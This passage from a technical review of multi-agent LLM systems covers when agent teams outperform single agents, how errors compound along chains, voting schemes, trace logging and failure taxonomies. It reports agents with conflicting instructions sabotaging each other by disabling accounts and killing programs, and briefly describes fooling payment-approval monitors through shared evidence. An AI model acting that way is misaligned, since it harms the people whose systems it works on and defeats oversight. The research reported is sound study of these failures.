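Its interaction with the single agent's success rate did reach significance, with p = 0.030 after Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark. But it was not significant after their separate correction for testing 19 coefficients at once. The trace-level measure also has only five values across the regression's 260 configurations, one per arrangement, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that differs between the arrangements.

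### Predicting when a team helps

Kim and colleagues wanted to predict the best arrangement from properties of the task and the model. They tested the full regression by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicting the rest. The cross-validated $R^2$ was 0.373, meaning the predictions accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates. A much simpler version, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination and their interactions added very little.

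The regression was better at ranking arrangements, correctly predicting the best one in 87% of held-out configurations, though those configurations came from benchmarks already represented in the data. For three newer models doing web research (GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3), it ranked the hybrid arrangement first each time, but a centralized or decentralized team did best.

The study's most prominent practical result is a threshold: adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It comes from two terms in the regression. Together they make the effect of adding agents proportional to

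$$0.040 - 0.236\,P_{\text{single}},$$

with $P_{\text{single}}$ in standardised units. The effect becomes negative when $P_{\text{single}}$ exceeds 0.170, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the exact position of the threshold is very uncertain.

The idea behind the rule is plausible, since a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement. The rule was also right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But each success rate in that test came from only 20 tasks, so one task changes the rate by five percentage points, and the typical 95% interval is about 20 points either way.

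The score of 15 out of 16 comes from comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams. In five of the 15 correct cases, the two differ by one task. Chance also favours the rule, because at least one of four teams will probably beat a single agent that scores low through bad luck, and all four will probably fall short of one that scores high through good luck. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. Even as a practical rule, it needs testing on more tasks and current models.

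### A search for software bugs

Searching for security flaws should suit a team, because agents can examine different code at the same time and one agent missing a flaw doesn't undermine the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents chose where to search and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned section of the projects' core code.

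With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | 102,000 | 310,000 |
| Tokens per vulnerability in core code | about 200,000 | 310,000 |

The coordinated agents found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so they found three times as many per token. Roughly half of the vulnerabilities they found were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't instructed to look. Counting only the core code reduces the per-token lead to about 1.5 to 1.

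Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this last measure. With only 21 finds on one side, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The comparison could also understate the coordinated agents' efficiency, because the 27 million tokens include their work outside the core code. A cleaner experiment would have both groups search the same code with the same number of tokens.

Freedom to search elsewhere was still valuable, but a developer could also give independent agents that freedom. Both methods used many agents, so the experiment measures the value of coordination among them, not the value of a team over a single agent.

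The two groups found 12 of the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, and the independent agents did miss more than 95% of what the coordinated agents found. However, the coordinated agents found more than half of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities.

### When agents depend on each other

Coordination is harder when agents build on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game, and measured coordination in two ways. One was the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the game. The other was code sharing, which shows how far an agent works on files that other agents also write. If an agent wrote a share $w_f$ of each file $f$, its code sharing is

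$$\frac{\sum_f w_f(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}.$$

An agent that writes all of one file and a quarter of another scores 0.15, while an agent that works only on its own files scores 0.

In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and substantial code sharing. All the games the groups built were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Measuring coordination therefore does not replace testing the final product.

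Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices, which leads to duplicated work and congestion. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half of their capability when two of them shared the work, compared with a single agent working alone. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, attributes the loss to poor social intelligence rather than poor coding.

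Teams can also fail because their members have conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and killing competing programs. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

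In its clearest comparison of a team with a single agent, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, who discussed the choice and voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The test deliberately made the shared facts misleading, so teams would probably fall less far behind a single agent in ordinary work.

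## How errors compound and recover along a chain

The simplest estimate of how often a chain of agents succeeds multiplies their separate success rates. For the four agents in the revenue pipeline, this gives

$$0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 = 0.813.$$

No agent fails more than one time in ten, but the pipeline would produce a wrong report almost one time in five.

The estimate assumes that no agent repairs an earlier agent's mistake. It also assumes that each agent, when its inputs are correct, succeeds as often in the pipeline as it did in its isolated test. The true rate is higher than 81.3% if the analyst sometimes corrects a wrong year, and lower if it performs worse with the longer instructions of a full run.

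### The product rule

If every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the run, then $N$ steps all succeed with probability $p^N$. To find the length $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
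| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

This length is a number of steps, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures tasks in human working time.

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Extending a chain from 64 steps to 128, with a 50% chance of completing it, requires raising step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, which would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark.

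The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for prediction. A developer who finds 5 errors in 1,000 test steps has a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of about 0.16% to 1.16%. The predicted length at which half of runs succeed then ranges from about 60 to 430 steps, even if the formula's assumptions hold.

### Whether step accuracy stays constant

Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately easy task to test whether accuracy stays the same throughout a run. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any error was a failure to carry out simple instructions.

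Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Carrying a wrong total forward can't alone explain this decline, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before.

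The growing length of the text and the mistakes in it were both likely causes of the models' falling accuracy. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after an entirely correct history, so length alone did some harm. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

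The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiments show that step accuracy can decline during a run, but they don't show how much it declines in current agents, because all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

Avoiding self-conditioning also does not correct earlier errors. A reasoning model that correctly adds the next number to a wrong total still has a wrong total. In the revenue pipeline, the analyst can do the arithmetic correctly but use the wrong year's figure.

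### Twenty subtasks in a row

*APIFlow-Bench* tested 19 newer models on subtasks separately and in chains of up to 20, so its results can be used to test the product rule. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks. The product rule therefore predicts that it would pass $0.949^{20}$, or 35%, of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. For all models together, the prediction was 41.4% and the result was 74.4%, counting only the simulated services where at least one model could complete the longest chain.

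Part of the gap comes from the grading. A subtask graded on its own passes only if its result is right, while a chain of 20 passes if the last result is right, along with any earlier results that later subtasks depend on. A mistake in a subtask that nothing depends on doesn't affect the chain's grade, and an agent may not have to do that subtask. Successful runs on these chains used a median of 14 calls for 20 subtasks.

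If only six of the 20 subtasks affected the grade, the product rule would give a success rate of 73% (six independent subtasks at 94.9% each), almost exactly what GPT-5.5 achieved. Without knowing how many subtasks counted, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between GPT-5.5's result and the product rule's figure for all 20 comes from selective grading and how much from the way errors cluster.

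There is good evidence that errors cluster. Of 219 failed runs on these chains, 169 left the service in the correct state and failed only on the final answer. All but two of those 169 came from two of the nine services. Longer chains were riskier mainly because they were more likely to include a part that caused trouble, rather than because every step added a small, equal risk.

### When errors occur together

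Errors in a chain often have a common cause. A vague request can mislead both the planner and the searcher, while a clear one gives neither any difficulty. For two steps $A$ and $B$, the chance that both succeed is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \text{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is zero if the steps are independent and positive if they tend to succeed and fail together. With two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, 100 runs might look like this:

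| Result | Independent steps | Covariance of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 |
| Only the first right | 9 | 5 |
| Only the second right | 9 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |

In both columns, each step fails in 10 runs. But when the failures overlap more, 15 runs fail instead of 19, so positive correlation between the steps' failures raises the pair's success rate.

The product rule can greatly underestimate the success rate of a long chain when some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of all requests are easy, so every step succeeds, and the other half are hard, so each step succeeds 80% of the time. The average step accuracy is 90%, so the product rule predicts a success rate of 12% for 20 steps. The actual rate is just over 50%, because the easy requests always succeed.

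Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue instead that positive correlation between errors makes success fall faster than the product rule predicts. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the short tasks. They treated a long task as equivalent to four short ones and predicted that the model would pass $0.758^4$, or 33%, of the long tasks, but it passed 22.2%.

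This comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion. The long tasks were different tasks, not four short ones in a row, and the ratio of four is an assumption. Applying the same ratio to all ten models puts eight of them above the prediction. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to pass 74% of the long tasks and passed 85%. The models' average success rate even rose slightly between the long tasks and the very long ones, from 50.5% to 52.1%.

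Khanal and colleagues reason that an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. This makes success less likely than if the agent recovered. But the product rule assumes that a single error already ruins the run, so further errors make no difference. A model has to allow for recovery to show how persistence lowers success.

### Clean, contaminated and failed

Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is always in one of three states: clean (free of uncorrected errors), contaminated or failed. A failed run can't be rescued. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, while a contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ or fails with probability $h$. The full set of probabilities is

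$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1-q & q & 0 \\ r & 1-r-h & h \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows are the current state and the columns the next state, in the order clean, contaminated, failed.

Let $F$ be the chance that a contaminated run fails before it recovers. At the next step it either fails, recovers, or stays contaminated and faces the same odds again. So $F = h + (1-r-h)F$, which gives

$$F = \frac{h}{h+r}.$$

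With $h$ at 5% and $r$ at 30%, the chance of being in the contaminated state is 0.05/0.35, or 14%, and the average time spent there is 2.9 steps. If $r$ falls to 5%, the chance rises to 50% and the average time to 10 steps.

The effect on a long run is considerable. With an error rate of 3% per step and $h$ at 5%, the state of the run after 100 steps is:

| Recovery per step | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
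|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 30% | 62% | 5% | 32% |

The product rule gives the 5% in the first row ($0.97^{100}$). An agent that makes errors at the same rate on clean steps but recovers quickly ends up clean 12 times as often. A run that is still contaminated when it stops at step 100 will usually deliver a wrong result, so the first column is the best guide to end-to-end success.

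Wang and colleagues conclude that survival depends mainly on the recovery rate $r$, but in the same model, preventing errors can work just as well. When $r$ is 5%, either raising it to 15% or halving the error rate $q$ roughly halves the rate at which runs fail, so a developer should choose whichever is easier.

The model treats $r$ and $h$ as constants, but they vary in real runs. An agent has little chance of recovering from an error while it is hidden, as many were in the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. The chance improves once the error produces a symptom, but by then the agent may have built a lot of work on the mistake.

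### What agents do after an error

An error's effect on later steps is difficult to measure because agents don't make errors at random. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have confused the model, or the file may have been hard to edit. Like most evidence that errors lead to more errors, these results are observational.

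Two results give better support for a causal effect. One comes from the experiment in which Sinha and colleagues changed only the errors in a model's history. The other, which Wang and colleagues also cite, comes from a comparison of repeated runs of the same task by the same model. After a tool call that departed from the usual route to a solution, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this increase, although an unusual call isn't necessarily a mistake.

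Fault injection provides causal evidence about recovery because the researcher chooses where to introduce the error. In one set of trials, agents flagged 91% of tool faults that came with an explicit error message, but only 59% of those that produced a plausible wrong value, such as revenue for the wrong year. Recovery also requires correcting the error, so recovery rates may be lower than these detection rates.

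Another study put faults into the messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Teams with a flat structure still succeeded on 53% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams succeeded on about 3%. In the flat teams, the correct information could arrive by another path. In a simple chain, an agent that receives a bad message may have nothing to compare it with.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of recovery in their 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never completely removed the error.

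This last finding is much less striking than it sounds, because the study included only failed runs and traced each one to the earliest error that led to the failure. An error that an agent had fully repaired could not have led to the failure, so the method leaves out complete repairs almost by definition. Zhao and colleagues found that complete repairs were common in successful runs.

In the failed runs, attempts at recovery typically didn't work because the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so it soon fell back into the same loop. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error often wouldn't have helped either. By the annotating model's judgement, this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

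Asking an agent to check its own work also doesn't reliably improve its reasoning unless it gets outside information, such as a test result. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, counts this among the field's most important negative results (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). Some attempts at recovery cause new errors. Retrying a payment, for example, can charge the customer twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying an action after its confirmation went missing duplicated the action's effect in 53% of trials.

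### Checks between steps

A check between two agents can stop an error before it spreads. For example, if a check after the searcher catches 70% of wrong figures, never rejects a right one, and gives the searcher one more attempt, the searcher's success rate rises from 90% to $0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.70 \times 0.90$, or 96.3%. By the product rule, the whole pipeline's success rate then rises from 81.3% to 87.0%.

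In long chains, the amount of repeated work depends heavily on where the checks are. At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 1,000 steps is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so with only a perfect check at the end, the whole run would have to be repeated thousands of times. A perfect check after every step would catch each error before later steps depended on it, so only about ten steps in total would need repeating.

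Adding a second imperfect check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. The chance that an error passes both is

$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the events that the first and second checks miss it. If each check misses 30% of errors independently, 9% get through. If the second check misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, 24% get through, and it has achieved little.

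Correlation between failures therefore helps when every step has to succeed, but hurts when only one of several checks has to.

Checks that read the same material are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. In the revenue pipeline, a second model that reads only the searcher's message would add much less than one that opens the company's accounts.

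### A million steps by vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to stop errors at every step. Their system asks a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are identical. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the correct one then wins with probability

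$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p$ at 99% and $k$ at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, compared with once in a hundred for a single answer. The chance of completing $S$ steps without an error is $P_{\text{step}}^S$. To reach a target probability $t$ for the whole task, the required lead is

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/S}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil.$$

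This number grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. For a 95% chance of completing just over a million steps, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of one answer | Required lead | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

The researchers tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a fresh agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025 that doesn't reason before answering, and $k$ was 3. The system made every move correctly.

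This single successful run shows that success is possible but can't confirm the predicted success rate. The result is still impressive, because the same model without voting would almost certainly have failed within the first few thousand moves.

Mistakes were not completely independent. To limit this, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. Without strict filtering, both were wrong much more often. Even with strict filtering, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

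The puzzle is also unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. Software can count the votes because two correct answers are always identical, whereas two good paragraphs of a revenue report would rarely match word for word. Larger steps cause a similar problem even in the puzzle, because answers that cover many moves match only if every move matches. The cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

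### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting also depends on the correct answer being the most common one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes reduces that to less than 2%. One such step can ruin a long run even if all the other steps are reliable.

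In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two rows of $n$ pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy and gave each step to a separate model call. Most steps had error rates near zero, but for OpenAI's o4-mini, some exceeded 50% when each side had 12 or more pieces.

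Extreme decomposition makes these steps fatal because each call sees only the current position and can't tell that an earlier call made a wrong move. Separating the steps keeps the model from being distracted by its earlier mistakes, but it also reduces the recovery rate $r$ to zero.

Pushkin and Abbé's alternative, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when a step looks difficult. It first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the replies match. If they don't, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. This can expose a bad move, because the moves that should follow it no longer work. LEAD discards plans that conflict with the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest, in which the winner again needs a lead of three votes.

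| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | Success with voting | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces per side, none with 15, and almost all with 16. These results are hard to explain if every step carries the same risk of error. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a step that the model consistently got wrong, which the number of steps predicted poorly.

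LEAD did not always do better than voting. With 14 pieces per side, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 100% of runs with voting and 84% with LEAD. LEAD also never revises a move it has accepted, although Pushkin and Abbé describe it as a form of recovery. In the three-state model, it lowers the error rate $q$ on difficult steps and leaves $r$ at zero. It can also miss errors on the worst steps. If a model makes the same mistake on a step 95% of the time, 13 replies will all agree on the wrong move in about half of runs, and LEAD will accept it without looking ahead.

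Different models had trouble with largely different steps. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could make long runs more stable, since a second model might give a different answer at a step the first consistently gets wrong.

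## Recording a run and classifying its failures

A developer needs a run's trace to find out what went wrong. Many systems log only each agent's output, but diagnosing a failure often requires seeing the agent's input too.

### What a trace has to contain

Suppose a user asks the revenue pipeline for a company's growth in 2025. Revenue was $80 million in 2023, $100 million in 2024 and $110 million in 2025, so the right answer is 10%. The searcher fetches the 2023 figure instead of the 2024 one, and the report gives a growth rate of 37.5%. A useful record of the two steps would look like this:

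| Field | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Searcher | Analyst |
| Versions | Model A, instructions v12 | Model A, instructions v7 |
| Time | 09:14:02 to 09:14:31 | 09:14:33 to 09:14:40 |
| Full input | Instructions, plus "Find revenue for 2025 and the year before" | Instructions, plus "2023: $80m. 2025: $110m. Calculate growth in 2025" |
| Tool result | Company accounts for 2023 and 2025 | 110/80 − 1 = 0.375 |
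| Output | "2023: $80m. 2025: $110m" | "Revenue grew by 37.5%" |
| Earlier output used | Step 1, the planner's task | Step 2, both figures |

The developer can tell from this record that the searcher opened the wrong year's accounts and that the analyst could see the years but didn't react to them.

If the analyst's input is missing from the record, the developer can't tell whether the analyst overlooked anything. The searcher's recorded output isn't enough, because a harness can cut or summarise a message before passing it on. The analyst would have given the same answer if the harness had shortened the searcher's message to "$80m, $110m", dropping the years. In that case, the developer should repair the harness, but if the years did reach the analyst, the developer should change the analyst's instructions.

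The other fields help settle different questions. A stored tool result shows what a web page or database contained at the time, even if the contents have since changed. The developer can use the time of a search to check whether the company had published its 2024 accounts by then. Version numbers show whether the agents used the same instructions the developer is now reading. If the searcher ran two searches and only one found the right year, the last field shows which result went to the analyst.

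Full inputs take up a lot of space, because each model call usually repeats the conversation so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and each agent reads the whole history, a run of 30 steps produces 30,000 tokens of new text but 435,000 tokens of input. Developers can save space by storing each message once and listing which messages the agent received at each step. The list shows what an agent could have used, but not which parts influenced its answer.

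### A shared format for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its traces are made up of spans, each recording one operation with its start time, end time and usually a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* apply this format to AI agents. In the revenue pipeline, the searcher's work would be one span, with further spans under it for its model calls and searches.

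The conventions give each piece of information a requirement level:

| Information | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as invoking an agent | Required |
| Agent's name, identifier and version | Required when available |
| Model requested | Required when available |
| Type of error | Required if the operation ended in an error |
| Token counts, and the model that replied | Recommended |
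| Messages that the model received | Opt-in |
| System instructions | Opt-in |

Opt-in information is recorded only if the developer turns it on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also make the definitions of an agent's tools opt-in. A system can therefore follow the conventions fully and still omit the analyst's input. It makes sense not to record everything by default, because messages can be very long and contain private data, but a developer who wants to diagnose failures has to turn these fields on before the failures happen.

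The error field covers operations that end abnormally, for example with a timeout. A search that returns the wrong year's accounts ends normally, so its span records no error. The links between spans are also of limited help, because they show which operation started which but not which earlier result an agent relied on.

The conventions are still changing, and the agent spans are marked "Development". According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added a way to record evaluation results, 1.40 added a span for retrieving information, and 1.41 added one for invoking a whole workflow. Developers who compare traces over time should record which version each trace follows.

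### How much full inputs help

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fuller record helps with failure attribution. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs. To collect them, the researchers placed a small program between each agent system and its language model. The program copied and forwarded every request and reply, so the researchers didn't have to modify the agents.

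Each trace contains the agents' inputs and outputs and any tool results that the program could observe. It comes with a description of the whole system, including the agents' prompts, their tools and the code that connects them. The example trace that Chen and colleagues print has no timestamps and no explicit links from an input to the steps that produced it, so even this benchmark does not provide the full record described above.

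The runs come from three systems. Magentic-One, which uses a fixed set of specialist agents, supplied 91 runs, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, supplied 85. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent. The researchers treated its functions, such as planning and tool use, as separate components. The tasks were general research questions, web tasks and software repairs.

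Three people experienced in building agent systems labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which failure became unavoidable. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, but the lower initial agreement on steps suggests that some runs allow more than one reasonable answer.

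Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, try to identify the agent and step responsible for the failure. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it named the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it named the labelled step.

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and system description | 66% | 30% |
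| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline result, an improvement of up to 76%, is the relative rise in step accuracy from 17% to 30%. The full record led to the right step in about 29 more of the 220 runs. Agent accuracy rose by 22% in relative terms, but the absolute gains were almost equal, at 13 percentage points for the step and 12 for the agent. Chen and colleagues base their conclusion on the relative gains, and conclude that finding the step depends more on full information than finding the agent does.

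Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points, and removing the system description lowered it by 7. Removing both lowered it by 13 points, less than the two separate losses combined, probably because some of the same information, such as the agents' prompts, appears in both.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled from logs of agents' outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from those logs. Missing inputs are only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4o identified the wrong step in 70% of the TraceElephant runs even with the full record. The comparison doesn't show how much a current model would gain from that record.

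In these tests, GPT-4o also received the task's correct answer or test result. Without it, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26% and agent accuracy from 66% to 59%. If a correct answer exists, it is worth storing with the trace.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

With enough traces, developers can count how often each kind of failure occurs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, the best-known classification for teams of agents. Experts built its categories from what they found in 150 traces instead of starting with a fixed list. MAST has 14 types of failure, called modes, in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures recorded in the full dataset, and one run can contain several failures.

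| Group | Modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
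| Verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

One system design failure occurred in ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company. A user asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation, such as "Qd4", and the agents built one that required pairs of coordinates. In an example of misalignment, one agent had the information that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't pass it to the agent in charge, which tried the wrong username repeatedly and gave up. In a verification failure, the agents reviewing another chess program made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, and missed errors in how the game worked.

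The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, but this figure comes from only 15 traces. Cemri and colleagues then used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label more than 1,600 traces. On a human-labelled sample, o1's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. That is accurate enough to roughly compare common modes, but a few wrong labels could considerably change the percentage for a mode as rare as withholding information.

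The traces come from seven frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The frameworks ran on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. These were all released between 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of agents.

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs in each of two frameworks. In ChatDev, they either rewrote the agents' role descriptions or changed the workflow so that work continued until a senior agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25% to 34% with the new descriptions and to 41% with the new workflow. The larger gain is five tasks (13 instead of 8), which could easily be due to chance. On a standard set of short programming problems, where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the better repair added only about two points.

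When AG2 solved school-level mathematics problems with GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised its accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. A new team structure with a separate verifier reached only 85.5%, which was not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, each repair raised accuracy from about 84% to about 89%, so the effect of a repair can depend on the model.

### Locating every error in a trace

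MAST's labels apply to a whole run, so they don't show where in the run a failure occurred. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels individual errors instead. Its dataset has 148 traces in an OpenTelemetry-compatible format, which contain 841 errors. Annotators recorded each error's span, category, supporting evidence, description and impact (low, medium or high).

TRAIL's categories cover reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last group includes technical problems that MAST leaves out, such as missing credentials and limits on the number of requests. An annotator using MAST might label the whole trace of the revenue run "missing or incomplete verification". With TRAIL, the annotator would mark the search as one error and the analyst's misuse of the result as another.

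The extra detail takes a lot of work, with labelling and checking a trace taking nearly two hours on average. Reviewers went through 63 traces and changed the labels on about 5% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement between annotators. This is weaker evidence of agreement than two people labelling the same trace independently, because the reviewers started from existing labels. Most spans also contain no error, which makes a low rate of changes easier to achieve.

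Models from early 2025 did badly at finding the errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the category right for 18% of the errors in research tasks and 5% in software repair. The traces averaged about 290,000 tokens for research and 620,000 for software, and accuracy tended to be lower on longer ones. A complete record can therefore be too long for a model to read well in one pass. One way to use full inputs without reading them all at once is to let the model open individual steps as needed, as GPT-4o could in the TraceElephant comparison.

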